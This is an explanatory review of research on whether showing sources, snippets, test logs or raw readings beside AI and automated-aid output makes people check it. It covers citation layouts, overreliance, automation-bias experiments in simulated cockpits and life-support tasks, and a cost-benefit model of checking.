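# Does showing the evidence beside an AI's claims make people check them?

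## What showing the evidence is supposed to achieve

AI systems that answer questions, summarise records or write software often display material beside their output that people can use to check it, such as links to web pages, passages from documents or the results of software tests. This is meant to help people compare a claim with its evidence and catch mistakes before they rely on it. Researchers have partly measured whether people do this, in laboratories, in workplaces and in the click records of commercial products.

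Google's AI Overviews, for example, are short AI-written answers with links to websites, and they have had prime placement on its search page since 2024. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, describes a search for when Bob Marley's home became a museum. The Overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Its three links led to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photos of a visit with no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia page that gave 1986 in one place and 1987 in another. A reader who opened all three would have had reason to doubt the answer but could not have confirmed the right year from them.

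Other errors in the same article were easier to catch. One Overview contained the false claim that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entering the Classical Music Hall of Fame, with a link to the Hall's own site, which lists him. A reader could have found the mistake with one click. When Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan, the Overview's answer was that there were no credible reports of it. A Daily Mail headline about the death appeared directly below, so he could see the mistake without clicking anything.

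### The forms that evidence takes

A *citation* is a marker or link in AI text that points to a source. The source is *raw evidence*, meaning material that a person can check a claim against, such as a document, a verbatim quotation, an instrument reading or a code change. The AI's own account of the source is not raw evidence, however detailed it is.

Chatbots differ a good deal in how they present their sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) catalogued nine chatbots as they stood in July 2025. All nine placed references in the text; six also used a sidebar, and five a footer. Seven responded when the reader hovered over a reference, typically by showing a small preview.

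Two properties of a layout matter for checking: whether a source's details are visible without any action by the reader, and how close they are to the sentence they support. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) built four layouts that vary both. A collapsible list hides the details and keeps them away from the sentence. A footer shows them at the end of the answer. A hover card shows them next to the citation, but only when the reader moves the cursor over it. A sidebar always shows them, level with the sentence. Each layout includes the source's title, its web domain and a snippet of its text. A snippet or quotation saves the reader from having to open the source, although a person or program has chosen which words to include.

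Other designs put whole documents in the same window as the answer. *Evidence-only assistance* shows search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. *Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by having them give their own judgment first.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, produce a different kind of record. In *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), OpenAI promises developers citations, test results and terminal logs (the record of commands and their output) with each task that its coding agent completes. Google (2025), under the heading "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", argues that scrolling through an agent's raw tool calls is tedious, so the agent in its Antigravity platform prepares task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings for people to review instead. A recording of the finished program running is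 raw evidence, or close to it, but a task list is the agent's account of its own work, and a developer who reads only the list has not checked that account against any evidence.

### From display to action

Between a link on a page and an error that someone stops, a person has to do six things:

1. Notice that there is evidence.
2. Open it, if it is not already in view.
3. Read the part that bears on the claim.
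4. Compare that part with the claim.
5. Change their judgment if the two do not match.
6. Act on the new judgment, by rejecting the answer, correcting it or looking further.

Losses at each step compound. If four people in five got past each one, only about a quarter would reach the end.

The later steps are easy to overlook, but someone can open a bad source and still believe the claim. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant inside the Edge browser. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and approved of a cited page because it seemed to come from an NHS trust. The interviewer then asked what the page was about. It was a training site for conversations with people in distress, and "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. With this prompting, the participant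 compared the page with the claims and saw the mismatch, but still called the claims correct because they sounded logical. They expressed some doubt only after a further question.

Most studies measure one or two of these steps, and a high result on one is weak evidence of a high result on the next. He and Liu had 372 people write a short argumentative essay with a chatbot's help, in one of the four layouts. Sidebar users moved the cursor over source cards about 33 times on average, against 6 times for users of the hover card, though some of those hovers may have been the cursor crossing the page. But sidebar users opened sources only 2.6 times, while users of the collapsible list, the layout that hides the most, opened them 4.5 times. As the chatbot supplied more citations, the critical-thinking scores of the sidebar group's essays improved relative to those of the collapsible group, so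 the ranking of the layouts depends on the measure. None of these measures counts wrong claims that a participant caught, and the task required everyone to cite at least four sources, which is more contact with the evidence than ordinary use demands.

### Reliance, and how to count it

An *overseer* is anyone whose task is to judge AI output before someone uses it, from a paid rater to a doctor signing a note. The main hazard for overseers is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for or weighing other information. A pharmacist shows automation bias if they fill a prescription because the software raised no alert, without looking at the patient's allergy record.

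*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's mistaken diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. *Underreliance* is rejecting output that is right, as when the doctor rejects a correct diagnosis because last week's was wrong. Parasuraman and Riley called these "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

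Automation bias refers to how a person works and overreliance to the result, so either can occur without the other. A pharmacist who never checks the software's output shows automation bias even on days when the software is right. A careful reader can open the source, misunderstand it and still accept a false claim, which is overreliance without automation bias.

Trust is also different from reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and warn that people may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. They also point out that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well without exercising any judgment. Suppose an AI is right 91% of the time. A person who accepts every answer is also right 91% of the time but catches no errors. A second person, who catches half the errors but wrongly rejects one correct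 answer in twenty, handles 90.95% of the answers correctly, so the two score almost the same despite behaving very differently.

For this reason, the two kinds of mistake should be counted separately, and readers need to know which cases each rate covers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. The second figure is a fair measure of the harm done by the AI, but a poor measure of how many of the AI's errors teams accept, because it leaves out cases where they began with a wrong answer and accepted another wrong one.

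Two further rates connect reliance to the evidence. The *opening rate* is the share of answers for which a person opens at least one piece of evidence. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, people clicked one or more of the listed sources 22–28% of the time. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong claims that a person rejects. It is most informative when researchers report it separately for people who opened the evidence and people who did not. If 80 of 100 people who opened a source rejected a false claim, and 30 of 100 who did not open it did too, the detection rates are 80% and 30%.

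Some of the 50-point gap probably comes from differences between the people rather than from the source. In a 2025 survey of US adults, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), 11% of those who answered a question on checking volunteered that they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. People like that would have caught more errors than average even without a source, but they will miss errors that don't look suspicious.

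### A means of checking or a badge

Without evidence, a reader has little to judge an AI's answer by except how plausible it sounds. Warren and colleagues argue that showing evidence in the same window saves readers from clicking through to outside pages and may allow better oversight. In their study, 208 participants judged an AI fact-checker's verdicts and overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong.

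US law builds on the same idea. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that software advising clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA says software for urgent decisions does not meet this condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The condition does not depend on how often clinicians who have time actually do the review.

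Another argument for showing sources holds even if few readers check them. Outsiders can use the sources to audit the company's claims, and one published audit can embarrass the company into being more careful, which also benefits the millions of people who never click. An audit by the AI startup Oumi uncovered the Marley error this way. How much an audit pressures the company depends on whether the company accepts the result. Google's spokesperson replied that Oumi's study "has serious holes", saying that its benchmark contained errors and did not resemble real searches.

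Critics of the practice think citations persuade people who never open them, by removing the doubt that might have prompted a search. Seymour and colleagues found that participants trusted links on matters of fact regardless of the website behind them, and in most cases felt no need to look further. One participant said they would not take the extra step if the answer already gave them what they needed. The researchers add that a model can make the same kind of mistake in a footnote as in its answer, and that the spurious footnotes they saw were as plausible as the errors in the text.

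The critics also complain that showing the evidence can shift blame to the reader. Below each AI Overview, Google prints the advice "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." With both the links and the warning in place, an error can look like the reader's fault, even if Google had good reason to expect that few readers would check. Kelley and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, are also wary of putting too much of the burden on users. One of their respondents wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

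Both sides could be right about different readers. Suppose that adding links makes people who open them more likely to reject a wrong answer, and makes everyone else less likely to. If 25% of people open the links, the average improvement among them must be more than three times the average loss among the rest for the links to do net good. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many people open the evidence, how much it helps them, and how much its presence reassures the others. Unopened links also do less harm when they tend to accompany true answers. Warren and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the benefit in the earlier experiment, where the researchers had vetted every source and overreliance fell even though most people opened nothing.

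### What each kind of study can show

Experiments are the best way to find out whether a design changes behaviour, since researchers can assign people to layouts at random and know which answers are wrong. However, the tasks are artificial. When Warren and colleagues tried out their study on a few volunteers, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore replaced the question "true or false?" with a choice between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, and added a five-minute limit. These changes were sensible, but they affected how much reading the researchers would observe. Participants also tend to be novices, who took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

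Records from products show what people do when no researcher has given them a task, but not why they do it. People may click because they doubt the answer, are curious or want to read more, and those who don't click may already know the answer. Surveys can ask for reasons, but people describe themselves favorably. About 75% of those who answered Kelley and colleagues' question on checking said they check AI output at least sometimes. By contrast, when Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of chatbot answers, they recorded click rates of roughly 12% or less on every system.

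In field studies, researchers observe professionals doing real work under deadlines, but often cannot tell which outputs were wrong. Court cases show who is blamed after a failure, but give almost no evidence of how often failures happen.

Audits test whether an AI's claims contain errors and whether the evidence shown would reveal them, without studying readers. Their results depend on the checker, which in Oumi's audit of Google's AI Overviews was itself an AI system. Oumi found that the share of correct answers rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026. Over the same months, the share of those correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

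## Theory: when is checking worth the effort?

Three rates determine how many of an AI's wrong claims people catch. Let v be the opening rate, d the detection rate among people who have opened the evidence, and b the detection rate among people who have not. Then:

share of wrong claims caught = v × d + (1 − v) × b

In the earlier example, d is 80% and b is 30%. If a quarter of people open the source, the group catches 42.5% of the wrong claims, and more than half of those catches come from people who didn't open it. If half of them open it, the group catches 55%. Opening the source raises a reader's chance of catching a wrong claim by d − b, so if the source doesn't help readers spot errors, getting more people to open it won't catch more of them.

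Strictly, v is the opening rate for wrong claims, which can differ from the overall rate because some people check only the answers that look suspicious.

### The reader's calculation

Whether to open a source is a decision under uncertainty. Let p be the chance that the claim is wrong, L the loss from accepting an error, and c the cost of checking. A reader who does not look has an expected loss of p × (1 − b) × L. Looking reduces this to p × (1 − d) × L but costs c. The reader therefore gains by checking when:

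p × (d − b) × L > c

Suppose one claim in twenty is wrong, opening the source raises the chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points, and each check takes two minutes. The reader then has to make 40 checks, on average, to catch one extra error, which takes 80 minutes. Checking is worth the effort only if an error would do more harm than the loss of those 80 minutes. A wrong date for a museum's opening rarely does that much harm, but an invented precedent in a court filing easily could.

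The inequality leaves out how checking affects correct answers. Checking is worth more if it sometimes keeps readers from rejecting a correct answer, and less if confusing sources lead them to reject one.

Moving the evidence closer to the claim lowers c. If a snippet beside the sentence cuts the check to 15 seconds and is as informative as the full page, checking is worthwhile when an error would waste more than 10 minutes. If the snippet leaves out context and raises detection by only 20 points, the threshold is 25 minutes, still far below 80 minutes. People should therefore check more often, although each check is less likely to catch an error.

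Readers also have to guess p. If seeing citations leads a reader to believe that only one claim in a hundred is wrong, their threshold rises from 80 minutes to 400, even if the true error rate is still one in twenty. Measuring how much citations raise trust in practice takes experiments.

A more accurate AI also raises the threshold, with more justification. Suppose a reader gets 1,000 answers and loses two hours to each error they accept. When 5% of the answers are wrong, they are all worth checking, and 10 of the 50 errors get through. When the AI improves and only 2% are wrong, the threshold rises to 200 minutes and the reader sensibly stops checking. Now 14 of the 20 errors get through. The reader is still better off, because the total time spent on checks and errors falls from 3,200 minutes to 1,680. But if the errors also harm others, such as clients or patients, those people are worse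 off than they were with the less accurate AI.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the AI's own justification, comparing seven models on five sets of mathematical and factual questions. The more accurate models tended to give justifications that helped raters less, mainly because raters missed more of those models' wrong answers. Training a model on preferred answers had a similar effect. On school arithmetic problems, raters who had accepted a wrong answer before seeing a justification caught the error after reading one 72% of the time before this training and 60% after it. The raters were small AI models, which agreed only moderately with 19 students in a side study. They also read the AI's account rather than raw evidence, so the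 finding bears more on b than on d.

It is debatable whether a reader who stops checking for good reason is overrelying when an error gets through. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that they are not. It gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. It argues that an unsure person who accepts the AI's answer has made a good decision even if the answer turns out to be wrong, and that researchers should grade the strategy rather than the outcome. That is fair to the reader, but anyone who wants to know how many errors reach patients or courts still has to count outcomes.

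### Testing the calculation with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people respond to effort and benefits in this way. In five experiments, 731 online participants had to find which of a maze's four exits could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an answer, which was right 80% of the time in the main tests. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

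Without a drawn path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in 25 × 25 mazes than in 10 × 10 mazes. Adding the path made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance in 50 × 50 mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand. The estimated difference was 1.74, apparently in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were nearly six times as high without the path (95% interval about 2.4 to 16).

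Some participants got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a drawn path. Written directions carry the same information but take more work to follow. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions than people with a drawn path, and about as many as people with no explanation. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay for a maze with an explanation. They gave up about two cents more for a drawn path than for written directions.

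Overreliance fell to zero in a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall. But only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate could well be several per cent. To draw the blue line, the software also had to have the location of the AI's error, and a system with that information could have corrected the answer instead.

The experiments support the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort. They provide less evidence about links, because the path was always in view and nobody had to decide whether to open anything. Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues had begun two studies that were much more like a chatbot with quotations. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped both studies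 early. They suspect that the highlighting saved little effort because even the longer passages, at five paragraphs, were easy to skim. Several participants reported skimming. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and almost any null result can be explained this way if nobody has independently measured the effort involved.

### Whether the evidence can settle the claim

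Even when checking takes little effort, it does not help if the evidence doesn't let the reader judge whether the claim is correct. Fok and Weld think this is why explanations of AI advice have so often failed to improve people's decisions. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that knowing how the AI reached the answer is usually no substitute.

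Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies, showing whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. In 21 of the other cases, the pair did not do better. In the remaining three, the pair did better even when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Such a clean split is a reason for suspicion, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the outcomes were already known.

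In one of their examples, a path through a maze is hard to find but easy to check. In another, an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source, so the reader can check the answer at a glance. In a third, the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights will be wrongly reassured.

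Evidence that can confirm an AI's answer may not be able to refute it. A path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's route is bad, but another route may lead to the same exit. Similarly, a source that fails to support a claim does not prove the claim false, and the reader has to start again. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits where the question is which one is nearest. They predict that showing the path to one exit would not help much, because the reader needs the other two for comparison. Many claims in chatbot answers also require a comparison. A link to one shop cannot confirm that it is the cheapest, and a link to one study cannot confirm what most studies find.

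Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reply in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that verification is not the only way to improve a decision. A warning that the AI is often wrong about a certain kind of case doesn't verify any particular answer, but it could lead a doctor to give more weight to what they can see in the patient. Guo and colleagues measure the value of information by how much it could improve a decision, then compare this with how much people's decisions actually improve.

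In a reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points over showing the AI's answer alone, even though such highlights cannot prove that a review is fake. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, so most of the gain may have had little to do with what the highlights conveyed. Fok and Weld explain such gains by arguing that almost any explanation makes people defer more to the AI, which improves their scores when the AI is better at the task than they are. They would not count that as a success, because the person adds nothing to what the AI could do alone, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as help.

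In the same paper, Guo and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner who already has all the facts of a case and the AI's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Real people can gain, but only because the explanation helps them use information they already had. A quotation from a document already on the reader's screen helps in this limited way, whereas a document the reader has never seen can tell even a perfect reasoner something new.

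### Trust as not looking

The account so far assumes that readers weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Much of the philosophy of trust suggests that people who trust don't do this. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), describes trust as accepting that someone could harm you while not expecting them to. She too distinguishes trust from reliance. After a poisoning scare, for example, people may still rely on the local shop for food because they have no alternative, but they are suspicious of it.

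In *Trust*, Baier (1991) calls trust "an alternative to vigilance". To trust someone with a task is to leave it to them and, for a while, see no need to check on them. On this view, not checking is part of trust, so people who trust an AI will tend not to open its sources. Baier is writing about people and ties trust to the other person's good will, which software may not have, but her point about vigilance still applies to software. One drawback she sees in checking does not apply, because a builder may quit if the client questions every move, while opening a chatbot's links does not offend it.

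The two accounts differ over what a designer can achieve. If people weigh whether checking is worth the effort, putting the evidence closer to the claim will get more of them to check. If they have stopped asking whether the answer is right, they will ignore the evidence even when it is close by.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found behaviour closer to the second account. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and recorded which other web pages they visited. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on properties of the answer. Some always checked and others never did. However, participants earned 10 pence per answer, apparently even if it was wrong, so they had little financial reason to react to signs of error.

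The maze experiments do not contradict this, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had tried to rule out trust as a factor. They gave the AI no name or personality, called its answers "suggestions", and let participants see it make mistakes during training. The effort of checking may therefore matter most to people who already have some doubt about the AI.

### When a few checkers are enough

A few outside checkers can put pressure on a company, so low opening rates are not necessarily a failure. Baier observes that institutions similarly use infrequent audits to hold officials to account, because constant checking is impractical or undesirable.

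Suppose 1% of readers open the source of a false claim, 80% of those notice the error, and 5% of those who notice report it. That is an average of one report for every 2,500 readers. If 10,000 people read the claim, there is a 98% chance that at least one will report it. A company that loses money or reputation when an error is reported has a reason to be careful with all its claims, since it cannot tell in advance which ones someone will check.

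Similarly, in Baier's shop, customers who have stopped trusting that the food is safe may still rely on security guards to deter poisoners, and the guards can do this without inspecting every jar.

For this to work, many people must see the same claim, or at least the same kind of error. Search summaries for popular queries may meet this condition. A chatbot's answer to one person's question often does not, and in the example, the chance of a report with a single reader is 0.04%. The source must also be open to outsiders and clear enough to expose the error, which rules out confidential files and vague pages. Someone must then receive the report, believe it and be able to penalize the company. The claims that get checked must also resemble the ones ordinary readers see, or the company can improve only the claims that get checked.

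Somebody also has to do the checking. If an unlikely error would waste five minutes for each of 10,000 readers, a two-minute check is not worthwhile for any of them, even though a correction could save the group hundreds of hours. Readers who assume that others are checking have even less reason to check, and if they all reason this way, the company has no reason to fear being caught. Checking is therefore left to people with some other motive, such as journalists, competitors, paid auditors and enthusiasts.

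Finally, the harm done before the first report has to be tolerable. In the example, about 2,500 people read the false claim before anyone reports it, which may be acceptable for a museum's opening date but not for a drug's dose. The argument is weakest for overseers, such as a doctor who signs an AI-written note and may be the only person who ever compares it with what the patient said.

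## Automation experiments with the raw readings in view

Psychologists studied whether people check automated advice decades before AI systems wrote prose. In simulated cockpits and control rooms, an automated aid reported faults or recommended actions, and people could compare its advice with raw readings on the same screen. The readings were clear and the researchers knew when the aid was wrong, so they could count the errors that people let through.

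### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simulated flight with an automated aid to students who flew without one. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on the wider research programme, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight flights lasting a little over eight minutes. Their main job was to use a joystick to keep a moving target lined up. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and told them which button to press. It handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

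According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers told both groups that the ordinary instruments were 100% reliable, and warned the students with the aid that it was highly reliable but not infallible. Afterwards, all the students with the aid remembered that the ordinary instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid still made many errors of two kinds. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not report, compared with 3% for students without it. A *commission error* is following the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. Students with the aid followed 65% of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

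Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. A student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the students added almost nothing to what it could do alone. The abstract of the 1999 article suggests that people without the aid did better, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much faith in its accuracy does not explain their errors. Their low estimate should have made them check more than was worthwhile. Those who made more commission errors tended to agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map (a correlation of 0.66). That seems closer to Baier's idea of trust, in which people stop watching, than to weighing the pros and cons of checking.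 But the students answered these questions after the flights and may have been making sense of their own mistakes. Checking also took more effort than it might seem, because the joystick task never paused.

### Telling people to check

Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students flying alone or in pairs. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Skitka also told some crews that they could verify the instructions and others that they must. A third group was told to verify everything and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

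Neither the second crew member nor the word "Verify" made a clear difference to either kind of error. Crews told that they must verify followed 55% of the wrong instructions, against 64% for those told only that they could, a difference that was not statistically significant. Crews who had learned about the errors followed fewer of the wrong instructions, though still 43%, and were no better at noticing unannounced events. The comparison had 48 crews on each side, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the prompt, but the result gives little reason to expect much from a standing notice like the one under Google's AI Overviews, which advises readers to double-check.

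### Had they looked at the gauges?

The flight experiments did not establish why students pressed the wrong button. They might never have looked at the gauge, or they might have seen it and believed the aid instead. Moving the evidence closer could help people who don't look, but would do little for people who look and disregard it.

Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a damaged aircraft. A computer message reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students read both accounts, answered questions to show that they understood them, and then chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, with different reliability figures for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the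 average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable than the other, most students followed it.

Two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also showed no general preference for the computer, but they did show a preference for action. In the nuclear scenario, students tended to favour the advice to shut down the reactor, whichever source it came from, especially if inaction could release radiation. The aid in the flight experiments usually prompted students to press something, so some of their commission errors may have come from a preference for acting rather than from deference to a machine.

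Skitka concluded that people in the flights had failed to look at the other readings, and that they would decide sensibly if those readings were as prominent as the aid's advice. However, the gauges in the flights had been on the screen all along. The scenarios went much further, by making students read the evidence, testing them on it, stating its reliability as a percentage and giving them nothing else to do. There were also differences between people that the average doesn't show. In the aircraft scenario, scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so one group leaned towards the gauges and another towards the computer.

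### Looking without using the evidence

Later experiments recorded which readings people looked at. For *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. The raw readings were hidden until a student clicked on them and then stayed visible for ten seconds, so the software recorded which ones each student opened. For each fault, the researchers had worked out which readings a student needed to confirm the diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, while the hardest also required the student to try control actions and watch the results.

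In the first experiment, 42 students had an aid that diagnosed the faults, and 14 worked without one. The researchers warned the first group to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. These students largely did, opening 93.5% of the necessary readings on average. They checked slightly less when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. This agrees with the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, although the effect of effort was much smaller here.

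After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students who had the aid accepted it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault was not especially hard to identify from the readings.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 11 had, and still followed the aid, even though the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis and the students had passed a test on how to interpret them. Manzey and colleagues do not report how many of the 24 students who caught the error had opened all the necessary readings. If all 24 had, the detection rate among students who opened everything was 24 out of 35, or 69%, and if some had not, it was lower.

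Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings did not fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it went through the readings at the same pace as when the aid was right.

This could mean that they had stopped taking in what was on the screen, or had taken it in and dismissed it. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students accepted it, five of whom had opened all the necessary readings. Only one of those five could correctly report the readings that contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following it anyway. Three others remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have supported the aid's diagnosis, when the reading they had opened was much lower. The last could not recall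 how two important readings compared.

Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The evidence for that explanation comes from only four people, and a memory test cannot show whether someone misread a number or read it correctly and then remembered it to fit their decision. The more general finding is better supported, since 16 of the 29 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis across both experiments had opened all the evidence they needed to reject it.

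Opening rates can therefore give a false impression of oversight. Students in the first experiment checked over 90% of what they should have, yet 43% of them accepted the one wrong diagnosis. Skitka's conclusion that people simply don't look is also incomplete, though it fits some of the earlier work that Manzey and colleagues describe, which used a similar life-support task. In those experiments, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it properly.

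### Experience, workload and training

Manzey and colleagues also tested the effect of having seen the aid fail. In the second experiment, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of those 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no clear difference.

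The early failure had a lasting effect on how people worked. Among the students who stayed for the longer session, those who had seen it opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the rest. Their stated trust in the aid gradually recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. The two groups differed only slightly in how many readings they opened but greatly in how many errors they accepted, so the early failure may also have made students read more carefully. However, students accepted only 11 errors in total, so a repeat of the experiment could easily give different numbers.

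Practice with an imperfect system helps only if people find out about its errors. In the life-support task, a warning light stayed red if a student ordered the wrong repair, so the mistake was obvious within about a minute. But someone who accepts a wrong date from a chatbot may never learn that it was wrong. They can use the chatbot for months and rarely notice an error.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on why people fail to monitor automated systems. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people fail to do so when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention, as the joystick did in the flight experiments. The problem affects both novices and experts, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible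 with the improvements that Skitka's and Manzey's teams measured, since some people in the best-prepared groups still followed wrong advice.

Workload cannot be the whole explanation, because the students in the life-support experiments had time to open nearly all the readings. In ordinary conditions, students with the aid diagnosed almost every fault correctly and found faults faster than students working alone. An employer could reasonably prefer to use the aid if it is rarely wrong and a wrong repair does little harm.

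### Pilots and accountability

Automation also affects the decisions of professional pilots, who are better trained than students and have more reason to be careful. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on ice forming on an aircraft in flight. The right response depends on whether the ice is on the wings or the tail. When an aid gave accurate information, pilots with it made more correct decisions than pilots without it. When the information was inaccurate, pilots with the aid did worse, even though the aircraft's movement contradicted the aid. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do than when it only identified where the ice was.

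In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors, but that feeling was not randomly assigned, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. When explaining their decisions, pilots were also likely to remember seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there, much as the students had remembered a normal nitrogen flow.

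Accountability has worked better on students. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

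One possible reason for the mixed results is that pilots already expect to answer for what happens on a flight, so an experimenter can add little accountability, whereas students earning course credit normally answer to nobody. If so, the threat of legal responsibility for unchecked output may increase checking more among people who have never thought about that responsibility than among professionals who already work under it. None of these experiments tested this directly.

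### From gauges to prose

Gauges are close to ideal as raw evidence. The students knew the gauges were always right, and each reading clearly either fitted the aid's advice or did not. A web page or medical record takes much longer to read, can be wrong, and may support half of a sentence without addressing the rest. The 11 students who opened every necessary reading and missed the contradiction were looking at a handful of numbers they had spent hours learning to interpret. A reader who skims a long article for one relevant paragraph has more chances to miss a contradiction.

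Other differences make it easier for readers of an AI's answer to catch errors. Most are not operating a joystick at the same time, and they can spend as long as they like on a source. They may also know enough about the subject to doubt a false claim without opening a source. In the cockpit, a student who ignored the gauges and the map had almost no way of telling a wrong instruction from a right one. The error rates in these experiments are therefore poor predictors of how many false claims a lawyer or a doctor would accept from a chatbot.

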